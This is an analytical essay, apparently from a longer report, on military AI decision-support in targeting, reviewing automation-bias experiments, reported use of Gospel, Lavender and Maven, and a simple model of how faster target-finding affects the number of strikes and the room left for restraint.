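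The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3) for the members of the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and performance in five practice rounds.

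The two groups were not equally good at the task. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a sensible reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

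Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that people deferred to the machine far more often in a simulated drone campaign with 135 participants, described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant identified the target again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

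When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their final choice to fire or withdraw went against their original identification in 61.9 per cent of those cases. Participants were initially right in 72.1 per cent of all rounds, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, so they lost most of their advantage over guessing to advice that was random. In a second experiment, which had 423 participants according to the Houston Herald, people again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed.

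This experiment had no human adviser for comparison. People followed a useless machine, but they might have followed a useless colleague just as readily. The 58.3 per cent also isn't directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3 per cent, which appears to include rounds where a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. But if cadets started out right about as often as in practice, excluding those rounds would raise their figure only to about 11 per cent.

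### Distrusting the machine or ignoring it

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, offers contrary evidence. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested how it affected combat decisions. They report strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property).

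In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), co-author of *Programmed to Obey*, summarises a study he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, but more detailed information eliminated the difference. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. His summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

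The result fits the doubts *Programmed to Obey* raises about heavy deference, but it compares deference to two sources rather than measuring how much officers defer overall. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a study of whether decision-makers will defer more to AI-generated intelligence or to human assessments. If officers approved 97 per cent of the strikes that analysts proposed and 92 per cent of those that software proposed, they would show algorithm aversion while still approving nearly all the strikes.

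Australian trainee officers seem to have ignored the machine in one experiment. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and others showed 81 trainees short films in which they operated a remote gun to protect colleagues on reconnaissance. A stranger walked into view with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainees had to shoot or hold fire. Some films carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

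The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. In one series of films, the trainees did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, often shooting a man who posed no threat. Correct labels didn't noticeably reduce these errors. With only 81 participants, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

### Why the results differ

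The quality of a person's own evidence probably explains much of the difference. Holbrook's participants relied on their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second, whereas the Australians could watch the stranger themselves. In the drone experiment, participants who gave way to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who stood by that answer.

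A warning that the machine can be wrong explains less. Dobos and colleagues suspect their trainees discounted the labels partly because the briefing had said the labels could be wrong. But Holbrook's robot also told people it could make mistakes, and in most cases they followed its advice anyway.

Real air-defence crews have both trusted incorrect machine output and rejected correct output. According to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), Patriot missile crews in 2003 trusted automated threat classifications over contradictory human observations, which contributed to the loss of two friendly aircraft. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The West Point researchers say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

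The same officer might approve a routine recommendation from the software without looking at it, then balk at the next one that night because acting on it would kill a family. An average of her decisions across the shift would not show either tendency clearly.

Aversion is also hard to measure. The West Point researchers define it as rejecting correct advice, and they report it in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. Those figures are almost certainly too high. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them, or roughly 258. The researchers count 229 rejections. If each one came from a cadet who started with a wrong answer and kept it, cadets must have started out wrong in almost nine out of ten of the rounds with correct advice, although they had got three-quarters of the practice aircraft right. In most of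 the 229 cases, the cadet had presumably agreed with the AI from the start. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

### Training and familiarity

West Point's training might explain the cadets' better results, since all cadets get some teaching on AI. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made no significant difference.

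The researchers accept that the experiment can't show that training was the cause. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets scored much higher on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, but that index did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. The cause may be something else about them, such as military discipline or the habit of treating identification as a serious job.

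Greater familiarity with AI may not steadily reduce automation bias either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft test to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the 702 members of the public. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. Giving officers only a brief introduction to AI might therefore increase their automation bias.

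Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' preparation is "probably not representative of the average military right now". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on cases from Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air defence, and recommends better design and procedures as well as training.

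Explaining an AI's recommendations can improve or worsen how people judge them. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced people's aversion to the AI and, according to the abstract, made them evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. The West Point researchers cite other work in which simplistic or mentally taxing explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

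A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. This matters for the human-judgement argument, which assumes excellent software. As the software improves, its users may examine the basis for its recommendations less, and an officer who has stopped examining it will also miss anything that might have moved her to spare someone.

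### Identifying a target and deciding to strike it

All these experiments are about trust in a machine's information or advice, whereas the human-judgement argument is about the further decision to spare a target accepted as lawful. Someone who never doubts the software's identifications might still often decide to spare a target.

| Experiment | What participants decided | What would happen to a decision to spare a lawful target |
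|---|---|---|
| *What is Human in Judgment?* and Horowitz and Kahn | Whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile | It couldn't arise, because nobody decided whether to fire |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Whether the target was enemy or civilian, then whether to fire | It could arise, but the reported reversals mix it with doubts about the identification |
| Dobos and colleagues | Whether to shoot or hold fire | The researchers would score it as an error |
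| *Black Box Warfare* | Whether to approve a strike | It would be hard to tell from distrust of the intelligence or concern about civilian harm |

In the Australian study's scoring, Dobos and colleagues equate the ethically correct decision with the one that the laws of war "would require", and they count shooting as correct when the stranger takes aim with a rifle. But the laws of war only permit that shot. Any requirement to shoot would have come from the trainee's orders and his duty to the colleagues he was covering. The case is also a poor test of mercy, because the stranger was about to kill somebody. Orwell's half-dressed messenger wasn't aiming at anyone, and a trainee who let him run shouldn't be marked down for it.

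Holbrook's experiment comes closer because participants first said what the target was and then decided separately whether to fire. The difference between 58.3 and 61.9 per cent means that the decision sometimes did not match the identification. Some participants may have insisted that the target was an enemy and still withdrawn, but others may have insisted that it was civilian and fired, which is the opposite of restraint, and the percentages don't separate these cases. Even those who withdrew from a target they called an enemy may have done so because the robot had made them unsure.

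It would be more informative to know how often participants withdrew even though they and the robot agreed that the target was an enemy. There may have been very few such rounds, since the task gave participants no reason to spare an enemy. Participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse their decisions than those who had first identified enemies, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill people they thought were civilians.

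The Israeli experiments are the most relevant to decision support because they involve actual approvals of strikes. An officer may refuse because she doubts that the target is real, because she thinks the strike would kill too many civilians and so be unlawful, or because she does not want to go ahead with a strike she accepts is lawful. More detail about the intelligence closed the gap between human and machine sources, which suggests that doubt about the facts explained much of that gap.

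A defender of the dignity argument could reply that motives don't matter. Shany and Shereshevsky count confusion and whim as reasons for holding back, so an officer who turns down a lawful strike because she dislikes computers has used her power to refrain. That is true, and the Israeli results are evidence against the claim that people simply approve whatever a machine proposes. But refusals that come from distrust should become rarer as people come to trust the software. In the human-judgement argument, the software is assumed to have earned that trust already, so the relevant question is whether anyone would still refuse its recommendations.

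We learn a fair amount from these experiments about when people believe a machine, but almost nothing about whether believing it makes them less willing to spare an enemy.

### An experiment on sparing lawful targets

A better test would remove doubt about the law and then see who holds back. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers show serving officers a series of files on enemy soldiers, each alone and far from any civilian. The evidence is so clear that nearly every officer accepts the target as lawful, and she records whether she does.
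2. Half the files, chosen at random, contain a detail that has no legal weight but might make someone hesitate. The driver is asleep beside his lorry, or washing in a stream. The other files have a neutral detail in its place.
3. Each file comes either from software or from a human analyst. It either states only that the target is lawful or adds the words "strike recommended".
4. Some officers get twenty seconds for each file and others get three minutes. All of them can open the full video.
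5. The briefing makes clear that the officers may strike or not as they see fit, and that neither answer counts as a mistake.

The main outcome is how often officers decline to strike a target they have accepted as lawful. A second measure is how much the humanising detail raises that rate, because an officer who declines to strike the sleeping driver and the ordinary one equally often may just be cautious or bored. The researchers should also record who opened the video and ask officers for their reasons afterwards. The evidence in step 1 has to be very clear. Otherwise, officers might accept more files from analysts than from software, and the study would compare different sets of targets.

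The test would need many officers if refusals are rare. If each officer made one decision, researchers would need about 200 officers in each of two groups to detect a fall in refusals from 20 to 10 per cent, at the usual 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance. They would need about 1,350 in each group to detect a fall from 10 to 7 per cent. Having each officer make several decisions would reduce those numbers somewhat.

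Shany and Shereshevsky's account of deference implies that officers defer only on the legal question. If so, officers should refuse to strike as often when software finds a strike lawful as when an analyst does. The hardest test of their account is when the software also displays "strike recommended". If officers refused much less often in that case, they would be deferring on more than the law, and the first view would have to rely on officers still having a formal choice, which no refusal rate could disprove.

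People who demand an effective choice would expect officers to refuse least often when they are hurried and the recommendation comes from software. Those officers should refuse only slightly more often when the driver is asleep than in the ordinary case, and giving them three minutes with the video should lead to more refusals for the sleeping driver. If an analyst's recommendation under the same time limit reduced refusals just as much, the critics' complaint would be about rushed approval in general. If neither time nor the source of the advice made any difference, the critics would have to explain why the conditions they ask for matter so much. Including both newcomers and long-time users of such software would also test the fear of moral deskilling.

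Heller would probably expect few refusals in any group, since he thinks mercy in war is rare. He would also want to know who benefits from it. The researchers could randomly vary the driver's name or apparent religion to see whether officers spare mainly people like themselves. If officers rarely refused, and did so mainly for people like themselves, that would support his view that little of value is lost when humans no longer choose. The permission argument depends on the number of refusals. Among 1,000 lawful targets, a fall in refusals from 20 to 10 per cent means a hundred more strikes.

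### From the laboratory to combat

In all these experiments, the participants knew that nobody would die. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the cadets, all volunteers, earned a small bonus in their course. An officer in a headquarters may be fourteen hours into a shift, with her own side taking casualties and a commander waiting for an answer. Fear might make her rely too heavily on the machine, as the Patriot crews did, or override it, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Laboratory figures therefore can't simply be scaled up for war, because they could either overstate or understate how often officers would follow the machine.

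The cadet experiment also did not test the effect of repeated use. The cadets saw ten aircraft and had an adviser that was wrong about half the time, and in the easier rounds they could discover this for themselves. A targeting officer may work for months with software that is nearly always right, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that she would check it less. Short experiments with unreliable advice may therefore understate how much people defer to machines. The proposed test would have the same weakness unless the officers first used the system for some weeks.

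Organisations also affect the result. The West Point researchers note that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault would lie with senior officers rather than with the operator's judgement. They suggest experiments on teams. A volunteer tested alone doesn't face pressure from a commander or from colleagues who want the work done faster.

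The War on the Rocks article argues that AI-generated target lists can narrow a decision so much that the reviewing officer never sees alternatives to a strike, or has them only nominally. This narrowing is the hardest condition to reproduce in a test. In the proposed test, every participant sees a "do not strike" option and is told that she is free to choose it. The results could show whether officers use that option when they have it, but not how often a real headquarters offers it to them.

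## Does faster target production use up the restraint the law leaves open?

The permission argument depends on how many recommendations officers receive, as well as how often they refuse them. An officer who refuses one recommendation in five will order four strikes if she receives five recommendations, and 400 if she receives 500. Software that finds targets faster could therefore bring an army closer to the maximum harm the law allows, even if she is as free to refuse as before and does so at the same rate.

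### A model with three numbers

A rough formula separates finding from refusing:

force used = L × d × (1 − r)

L is the number of lawful targets, d is the share of them the army finds, and r is the share of found targets that people decide to spare. The figures in this table are invented.

| Army | Lawful targets (L) | Found (d) | Spared once found (r) | Struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow search, people sometimes refuse | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 40 |
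| Slow search, nobody refuses | 1,000 | 5% | 0% | 50 |
| Fast search, people sometimes refuse | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 400 |
| Fast search, nobody refuses | 1,000 | 50% | 0% | 500 |

Suppose an army that searches for targets slowly, and whose officers sometimes refuse to strike, carries out 40 strikes. Targeting software raises that to 400, and replacing the officers with law-abiding autonomous weapons then raises it to 500. With the weapons but not the software, the army would carry out only 50. On these numbers, someone who objects to autonomous weapons because they would use too much lawful force should worry much more about the software.

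Other numbers could reverse this. Finding ten times as many targets multiplies strikes by ten, while ending refusals multiplies them by 1/(1 − r), which is only 1.25 when r is 20 per cent. Ending refusals would increase strikes more if people had been sparing over nine in ten of the targets they found. Heller thinks mercy in war is rare, but r also includes refusals for military and political reasons, so it could be much higher than the rate of mercy.

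Officers could in principle cancel out the software's effect, but to keep the fast army at 40 strikes they would have to spare 460 of the 500 targets it found, or 92 per cent. Even at the same refusal rate as in the slow army, they would prevent 100 strikes instead of ten.

### What the formula leaves out

An army needs aircraft and bombs as well as targets. If it can carry out only 100 strikes, finding 500 targets changes which ones it hits but not how many. The other 400 remain on the list to be struck later, because nobody has decided to spare them.

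The formula also treats L as fixed, although an enemy can rebuild a radar station or recruit another driver. And it assumes every target is equally likely to be found, whereas armies usually find the easy ones first.

Finding targets faster may also change how often people refuse. An officer with ten times as many files has less time for each, which could lower r. But an army with plenty of targets can be more selective, and software could help it select them. According to an article in War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser consider whether it should. Its hypothetical example is an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks, which his death would almost certainly end. The article suggests that AI could flag such consequences and present the case against its own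 side's recommendations.

Militaries would have to want AI tools that help prevent civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on the subject, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them".

Finally, the formula counts strikes over a period. Supporters of fast targeting can argue that it wins wars sooner. On this view, an army that strikes 400 targets in a month may do less harm than one that strikes 40 a month for a year, because the slower campaign involves 480 strikes and a year of hunger and displacement.

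### Spared or never found

Of the 1,000 lawful targets, the slow army finds 50, and its officers spare ten of them. The fast army finds 500, and its officers spare 100. The fast army therefore kills ten times as many people, 400 rather than 40, but its officers also decide ten times as often to let somebody live. By the standard of the dignity argument, nothing has got worse. Whether the permission argument counts against the fast army depends on whether it matters that the slow army missed so many people.

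One answer is that faster target production removes no morally important restraint when it only finds targets that would have gone unnoticed. A lorry driver who survives because no one noticed his lorry wasn't spared out of humanity, whereas Orwell saw the man and chose not to shoot. If ignorance counted as restraint, an army could become more humane by making its surveillance worse. The law encourages the opposite, since it requires attackers to check their targets, and better intelligence can also reveal families in the same building. Armies also don't always hold fire when they can't find the enemy. They may shell the whole wood instead, so finding fewer targets doesn't guarantee less violence.

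The other answer is that the gap between the harm the law allows and the harm armies actually do is useful whatever causes it. Shany and Shereshevsky value the freedom not to attack partly because it makes total war less likely, and slow searches for targets have the same effect. The states that agreed Additional Protocol I in 1977 allowed attacks on nearly every enemy soldier at a time when most of them were hard to find. They might have written tighter rules if they had expected armies to find half of the enemy's soldiers in a week, though this is a guess.

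Lawyers have met the same problem with surveillance. In a 2012 case about police who had tracked a car by GPS for four weeks, the American judge Samuel Alito observed that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because following someone for weeks was difficult and costly. People lost some of that protection when tracking became cheap, even though respect for their privacy was not what had held the police back.

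Each answer seems right about a different thing. Slowness is not a virtue in itself, and the driver has no right to go unnoticed by his enemies. But slowness can limit destruction, as fog can save a town by grounding a bomber. When the fog clears, the commander has to decide how much of the town to bomb, a decision she didn't face while the bomber was grounded. Armies face the same kind of decision when software finds targets faster. If they go on striking four in every five targets they find, they have chosen a much more destructive war, and the officer's unchanged rate of refusal doesn't show that anybody considered whether they should.

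The permission argument takes a different form when applied to decision support. The objection is that an army has removed a large limit on its violence and put no deliberate limit in its place. The objection to autonomous weapons was that they turn "may attack" into "will attack", which decision support doesn't do, because r can stay where it was. The argument therefore counts against adopting fast targeting software without a deliberate limit, but not against the software itself.

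### Gospel and Lavender

The war in Gaza that began in October 2023 made two Israeli systems well known. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, according to press reports, rates individuals by how likely they are to be militants.

The best evidence about speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military. He told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting of May 2021, he said, a new machine produced 100 in a single day, and the army attacked half of them. Later reports identified the machine as Gospel. On those figures, the daily rate rose more than 700-fold, but he was comparing an ordinary year with an 11-day war, when any army would look harder for targets. He was also describing an achievement from his own time in command.

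Kochavi's remark that the army attacked half of the targets is rare evidence of what happens after the machine produces a list of targets. If officers chose to spare the other half, r was 50 per cent, well above the figure in the invented example. But the army may instead have run out of time or aircraft, or kept some targets for the next war.

In early November 2023, the Israeli military said that its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza. The figure doesn't separate the targets that software proposed from those that analysts found on their own.

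The claims about approval times come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts were reported in April 2024 by *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. The officers said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note on how software affects judgements about civilian harm, cites the article as part of its evidence that armies are building AI into targeting.

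The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. However, Shany and Shereshevsky cite that response and a later army statement as explaining that Israel uses AI tools when it identifies targets. The remaining dispute is over whether Lavender itself labelled people as militants, and how much checking the analysts did.

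If the officers' account is accurate, an approval in 20 seconds is evidence against the view that the reviewer had an effective choice. It is weaker evidence about the permission argument. Listing someone was not the same as attacking them, and the figure of 37,000 doesn't show how many people the army attacked or decided to leave alone. The formula doesn't cover the tenth whom Lavender reportedly misidentified, because they were not lawful targets.

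### A thousand targets in a day

The American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is better documented, at least on numbers. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, gave later totals in video messages reported by Israel National News and in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) includes the count the White House published for the first 38 days. The daily averages in the table are calculated from these totals, most of which the officials gave as "more than" a stated number.

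| Day of the war | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Bloomberg Government |
| 12 | 5,500 | about 410 | DefenseScoop |
| 26 | 10,000 | about 320 | Israel National News |
| 38 | 13,000 | 250 | Klare |

The pace fell by about three-quarters. Planners had drawn up targets for the opening attack before the war, so the first day mostly shows how quickly the United States could deliver strikes it had already prepared. The later figures better reflect how fast it could find and hit targets during the war, and 250 a day is still a lot.

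These totals don't show how much of the pace was due to AI. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but gives no calculation. Bloomberg Government reports that Cooper himself called the opening nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. Doubling in 23 years is far less startling, and some of the increase could have come from having more aircraft and missiles within range.

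The clearest measurement of Maven's contribution comes from military exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using it matched the output of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. An army could keep its staff and find many more targets, or it could cut most of the staff. Either way, far fewer people handle each target, which means fewer people have a chance to leave it off the list.

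### What officials have confirmed

Named officials have confirmed that AI helped. Cooper said that AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but he didn't name a system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, named Maven in sworn testimony. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, he said that Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 distinct targets with over 2,000 munitions within 96 hours.

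Which language model was running inside Maven is less certain. Most press reports name Anthropic's Claude. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Maven "powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*). Stanley's testimony instead credits Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. The government filed the testimony to defend the gas turbines at an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit (L'Orient Today, *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran*), so it had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance. Both models may have been in use.

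It is also hard to judge how much any language model contributes. The claim that such models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from image recognition, comes from one anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites.

No official has said how long officers spent on each target. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, but this assumes that one person made all the decisions in a row that day. Fifty officers working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each target, and they could have had weeks for targets chosen before the war. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, but this doesn't establish how many strikes they approved too quickly.

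The most important missing figure is the number of targets that people rejected. Thirteen thousand strikes could mean that the United States found 14,000 targets and rejected 7 per cent of them, or that it found 26,000 and rejected half. The second case would involve far more restraint than the first, but the published totals fit both. An army could easily answer the question if it logged each recommendation, what became of it and why. The reasons matter because a target passed over for lack of aircraft isn't evidence of restraint.

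### Running out of targets

On the twelfth day of the war, President Donald Trump told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left" to target. US forces then struck more than 7,000 further targets in under four weeks. Either Trump was exaggerating or the supply of targets was much less fixed than the L in the formula.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. In May, American planners were reported to have drawn up a new target list in case fighting resumed. EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026), relying on unnamed officials, describes most of the new targets as much harder to find and destroy than those already hit. The new targets included underground sites and mobile missile launchers. In July, according to PBS, US forces were still striking command centres, air defences and launch sites.

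Later that month, Cooper advised halting two weeks of bombing around the Strait of Hormuz. He reasoned that the strikes had badly weakened Iran's ability to attack ships and that the designated targets were mostly exhausted, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). Trump had been leaning towards a return to major combat, but decided to stop bombing the strait.

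This was a choice to refrain, and one such decision by a president can spare more people than thousands of officers at their screens. But it also poses a problem for anyone who relies on such choices, because if the sources are right, one reason for stopping was that the target list had nearly run out. That kind of restraint weakens as software gets better at refilling the list. Klare writes that Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

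Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and ships in the strait. The Iran war is therefore weak evidence that a faster campaign does less harm by ending sooner, although a slower one might have gone no better.

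### Precision and other causes of civilian harm

Targeting software can reduce the bystander deaths per strike and still increase the total, if it also increases the number of strikes. Supporters often say the software makes strikes more precise, and Dorsey, who is mainly concerned with the risks, accepts that such tools can in some cases help to protect civilians. But suppose the slow army in the table kills one bystander per strike on average, or 40 in all. If the fast army's software halves that rate, its 400 strikes kill 200. The software would have to prevent nine in ten bystander deaths per strike to keep the total at 40.

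The Pentagon's early use of Maven offers some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. But American rules for strikes in Somalia also changed in 2017. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the military could previously attack only people who posed a threat to the United States, while the new rules let it attack anyone it judged to be a member of the armed group Al Shabab, with less vetting by other agencies.

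The old rule is a good example of chosen restraint. If members of Al Shabab were lawful targets, the United States spared many of them as a matter of policy until 2017. In the formula's terms, people lowered r in the same year that software may have raised d. Either change, or both, could have caused a later rise in civilian deaths.

The effect of using software to find targets can be easier to see in a single strike. In October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Whichever account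 is true, a person decided to attack, but he might never have faced that decision without the software.

In Gaza there are even more possible causes. Shany and Shereshevsky mention anger, hatred and vengeance, loose interpretations of the law, and militants who fought from among civilians in a crowded city. They think software may also have contributed, through its speed, its errors or the moral distance it put between operators and targets. In December 2024 the New York Times reported, in an investigation that Dorsey also cites, that Israel had relaxed its rules to let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike on Hamas fighters.

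If the causes multiply each other, as they do in the formula, there may be no single answer to what share of the deaths was due to the software and what share to vengeance. Going from the slow army that sometimes refuses to the fast army that never refuses adds 460 strikes. Faster search alone would add 360, and the loss of restraint alone would add ten. The remaining 90 happen only because the army has both. An angry army with a slow search soon runs out of people to attack, so its anger does more damage when software supplies more names.

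## How far the argument reaches into intelligence analysis

An analyst who sorts drone video may finish her work days before a strike and never learn that it happened. One might therefore reasonably expect the human-judgement argument to weaken steadily as a system's role becomes more remote from the strike. It would apply fully to a loitering drone, partly to a ranked list of targets, and hardly at all to software that merges sensor feeds.

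If a formal choice is enough, the human-judgement argument doesn't weaken as software gets further from the attack, because an officer can still call off the attack however much software came before her. Distance doesn't weaken the permission argument either, since analysis software helps an army find more targets. Distance could matter to people who demand an effective choice. They care about what the officer knows when she decides, and most of that comes from analysis.

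### Orwell's runner on a screen

Suppose a drone is filming the trenches outside Huesca when the half-dressed man jumps out and runs. Orwell saw the man himself, but the officer who will approve or refuse the strike is in a headquarters miles away, and will learn that he is holding up his trousers only if every earlier stage passes that detail on.

At dawn, a camera a few thousand metres up can record a man as only a few pixels, and software doesn't cause that loss of detail.

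If the picture is sharp, detection software draws a box around the man and attaches a label, perhaps "enemy soldier". Somebody chose the possible labels when the army prepared its training images, and almost certainly didn't include "holding up his trousers". The label is correct, but any later stage that works only from the label can't take into account that he was holding up his trousers.

Other software combines the box with the position of the trench and an intercepted radio message, and classifies him as a probable messenger, which was also Orwell's guess. The ranking software places him above a sentry because he may be carrying orders. The officer's screen shows an enemy messenger on foot, a score of 96 per cent, and no civilians within 200 metres. Every item is true and answers a legal or military question.

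In this example, the software removed the reason for mercy when it labelled the video, long before anyone ranked or recommended anything. The ranking software sits much closer to the strike, but the reason was already gone by then. A step's distance from the strike is therefore a poor guide to whether the argument applies to it. It matters more whether the officer can check the material the earlier step worked from. She can see what Orwell saw if the label links to the clip and she has time to watch it, but extra time won't help her if the system keeps only the label.

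As an invented example, suppose a detail like this has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of five hand-offs. It then reaches the officer about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If she also opens the original video half the time, and always notices the detail when she does, she learns of it about two-thirds of the time. The calculation is the same whether people or programs make the hand-offs.

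### Choices that later look like facts

Other people's choices also affect the lorry driver's case before it reaches the officer's queue. One engineer might have decided that any lorry stopping at a military site three times in a week counts as a supply vehicle. Another might have set the software to nominate everyone who scored above 80, because a lower threshold produced more names than the staff could handle. A designer might have left the lorry's other journeys off the summary to keep the screen tidy. All three might have done this without thinking they were deciding whether a man should live. The officer reads "supply vehicle, nominated" and takes it as information, although it depends on all three choices.

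Choices like these can also spare people. If the engineer had picked 90 instead of 80, perhaps twenty of the forty drivers would never have entered the queue. If he had done so because he wanted the army to kill fewer people, his choice to refrain would count as much as twenty refusals by the officer under the permission argument. It would count for less under the dignity argument, because he would have made it before there was any particular driver to decide about.

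An article in E-International Relations (2022) treats a military decision as the output of a process, so that changing the process changes the decision. It discusses "decision points", the moments in an operation when planners expect the commander will need to make a choice. US Army and Marine Corps staff list these moments beforehand, with the courses of action available at each, in what is essentially a spreadsheet. If software determines when a decision point has arrived, it affects when the commander decides and which options she is given.

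But staffs can fill in that spreadsheet without AI. Planners who fix a commander's options days ahead have already narrowed her choice, and the same article notes that some scholars of command find decision points too inflexible. Software probably makes the narrowing harder to trace. A commander can ask a planner why an option isn't on the sheet, but it may be unclear whether software was used at all. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) says that the Pentagon, when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, answered that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. A military that can't establish whether software was involved is unlikely to know who set the software's thresholds, or why.

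### Twelve people in a farmhouse

Taylor Woodcock, a lawyer, has examined how software affects a commander's judgement of proportionality. She separates software that would recommend an answer, such as "proportionate", from software that only supplies information, such as how many civilians are in an area.

Woodcock thinks commanders shouldn't rely on software to judge whether a strike is proportionate, even if engineers could build it. Such software would compare a proposed strike with patterns in its training data, but the law requires judging each strike in its own circumstances. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Lawyers measure a commander's judgement against what a reasonable military commander would decide, and commanders learn what is reasonable by training, arguing and deciding alongside one another. The judgement also involves valuing human life, which she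 thinks a machine cannot do.

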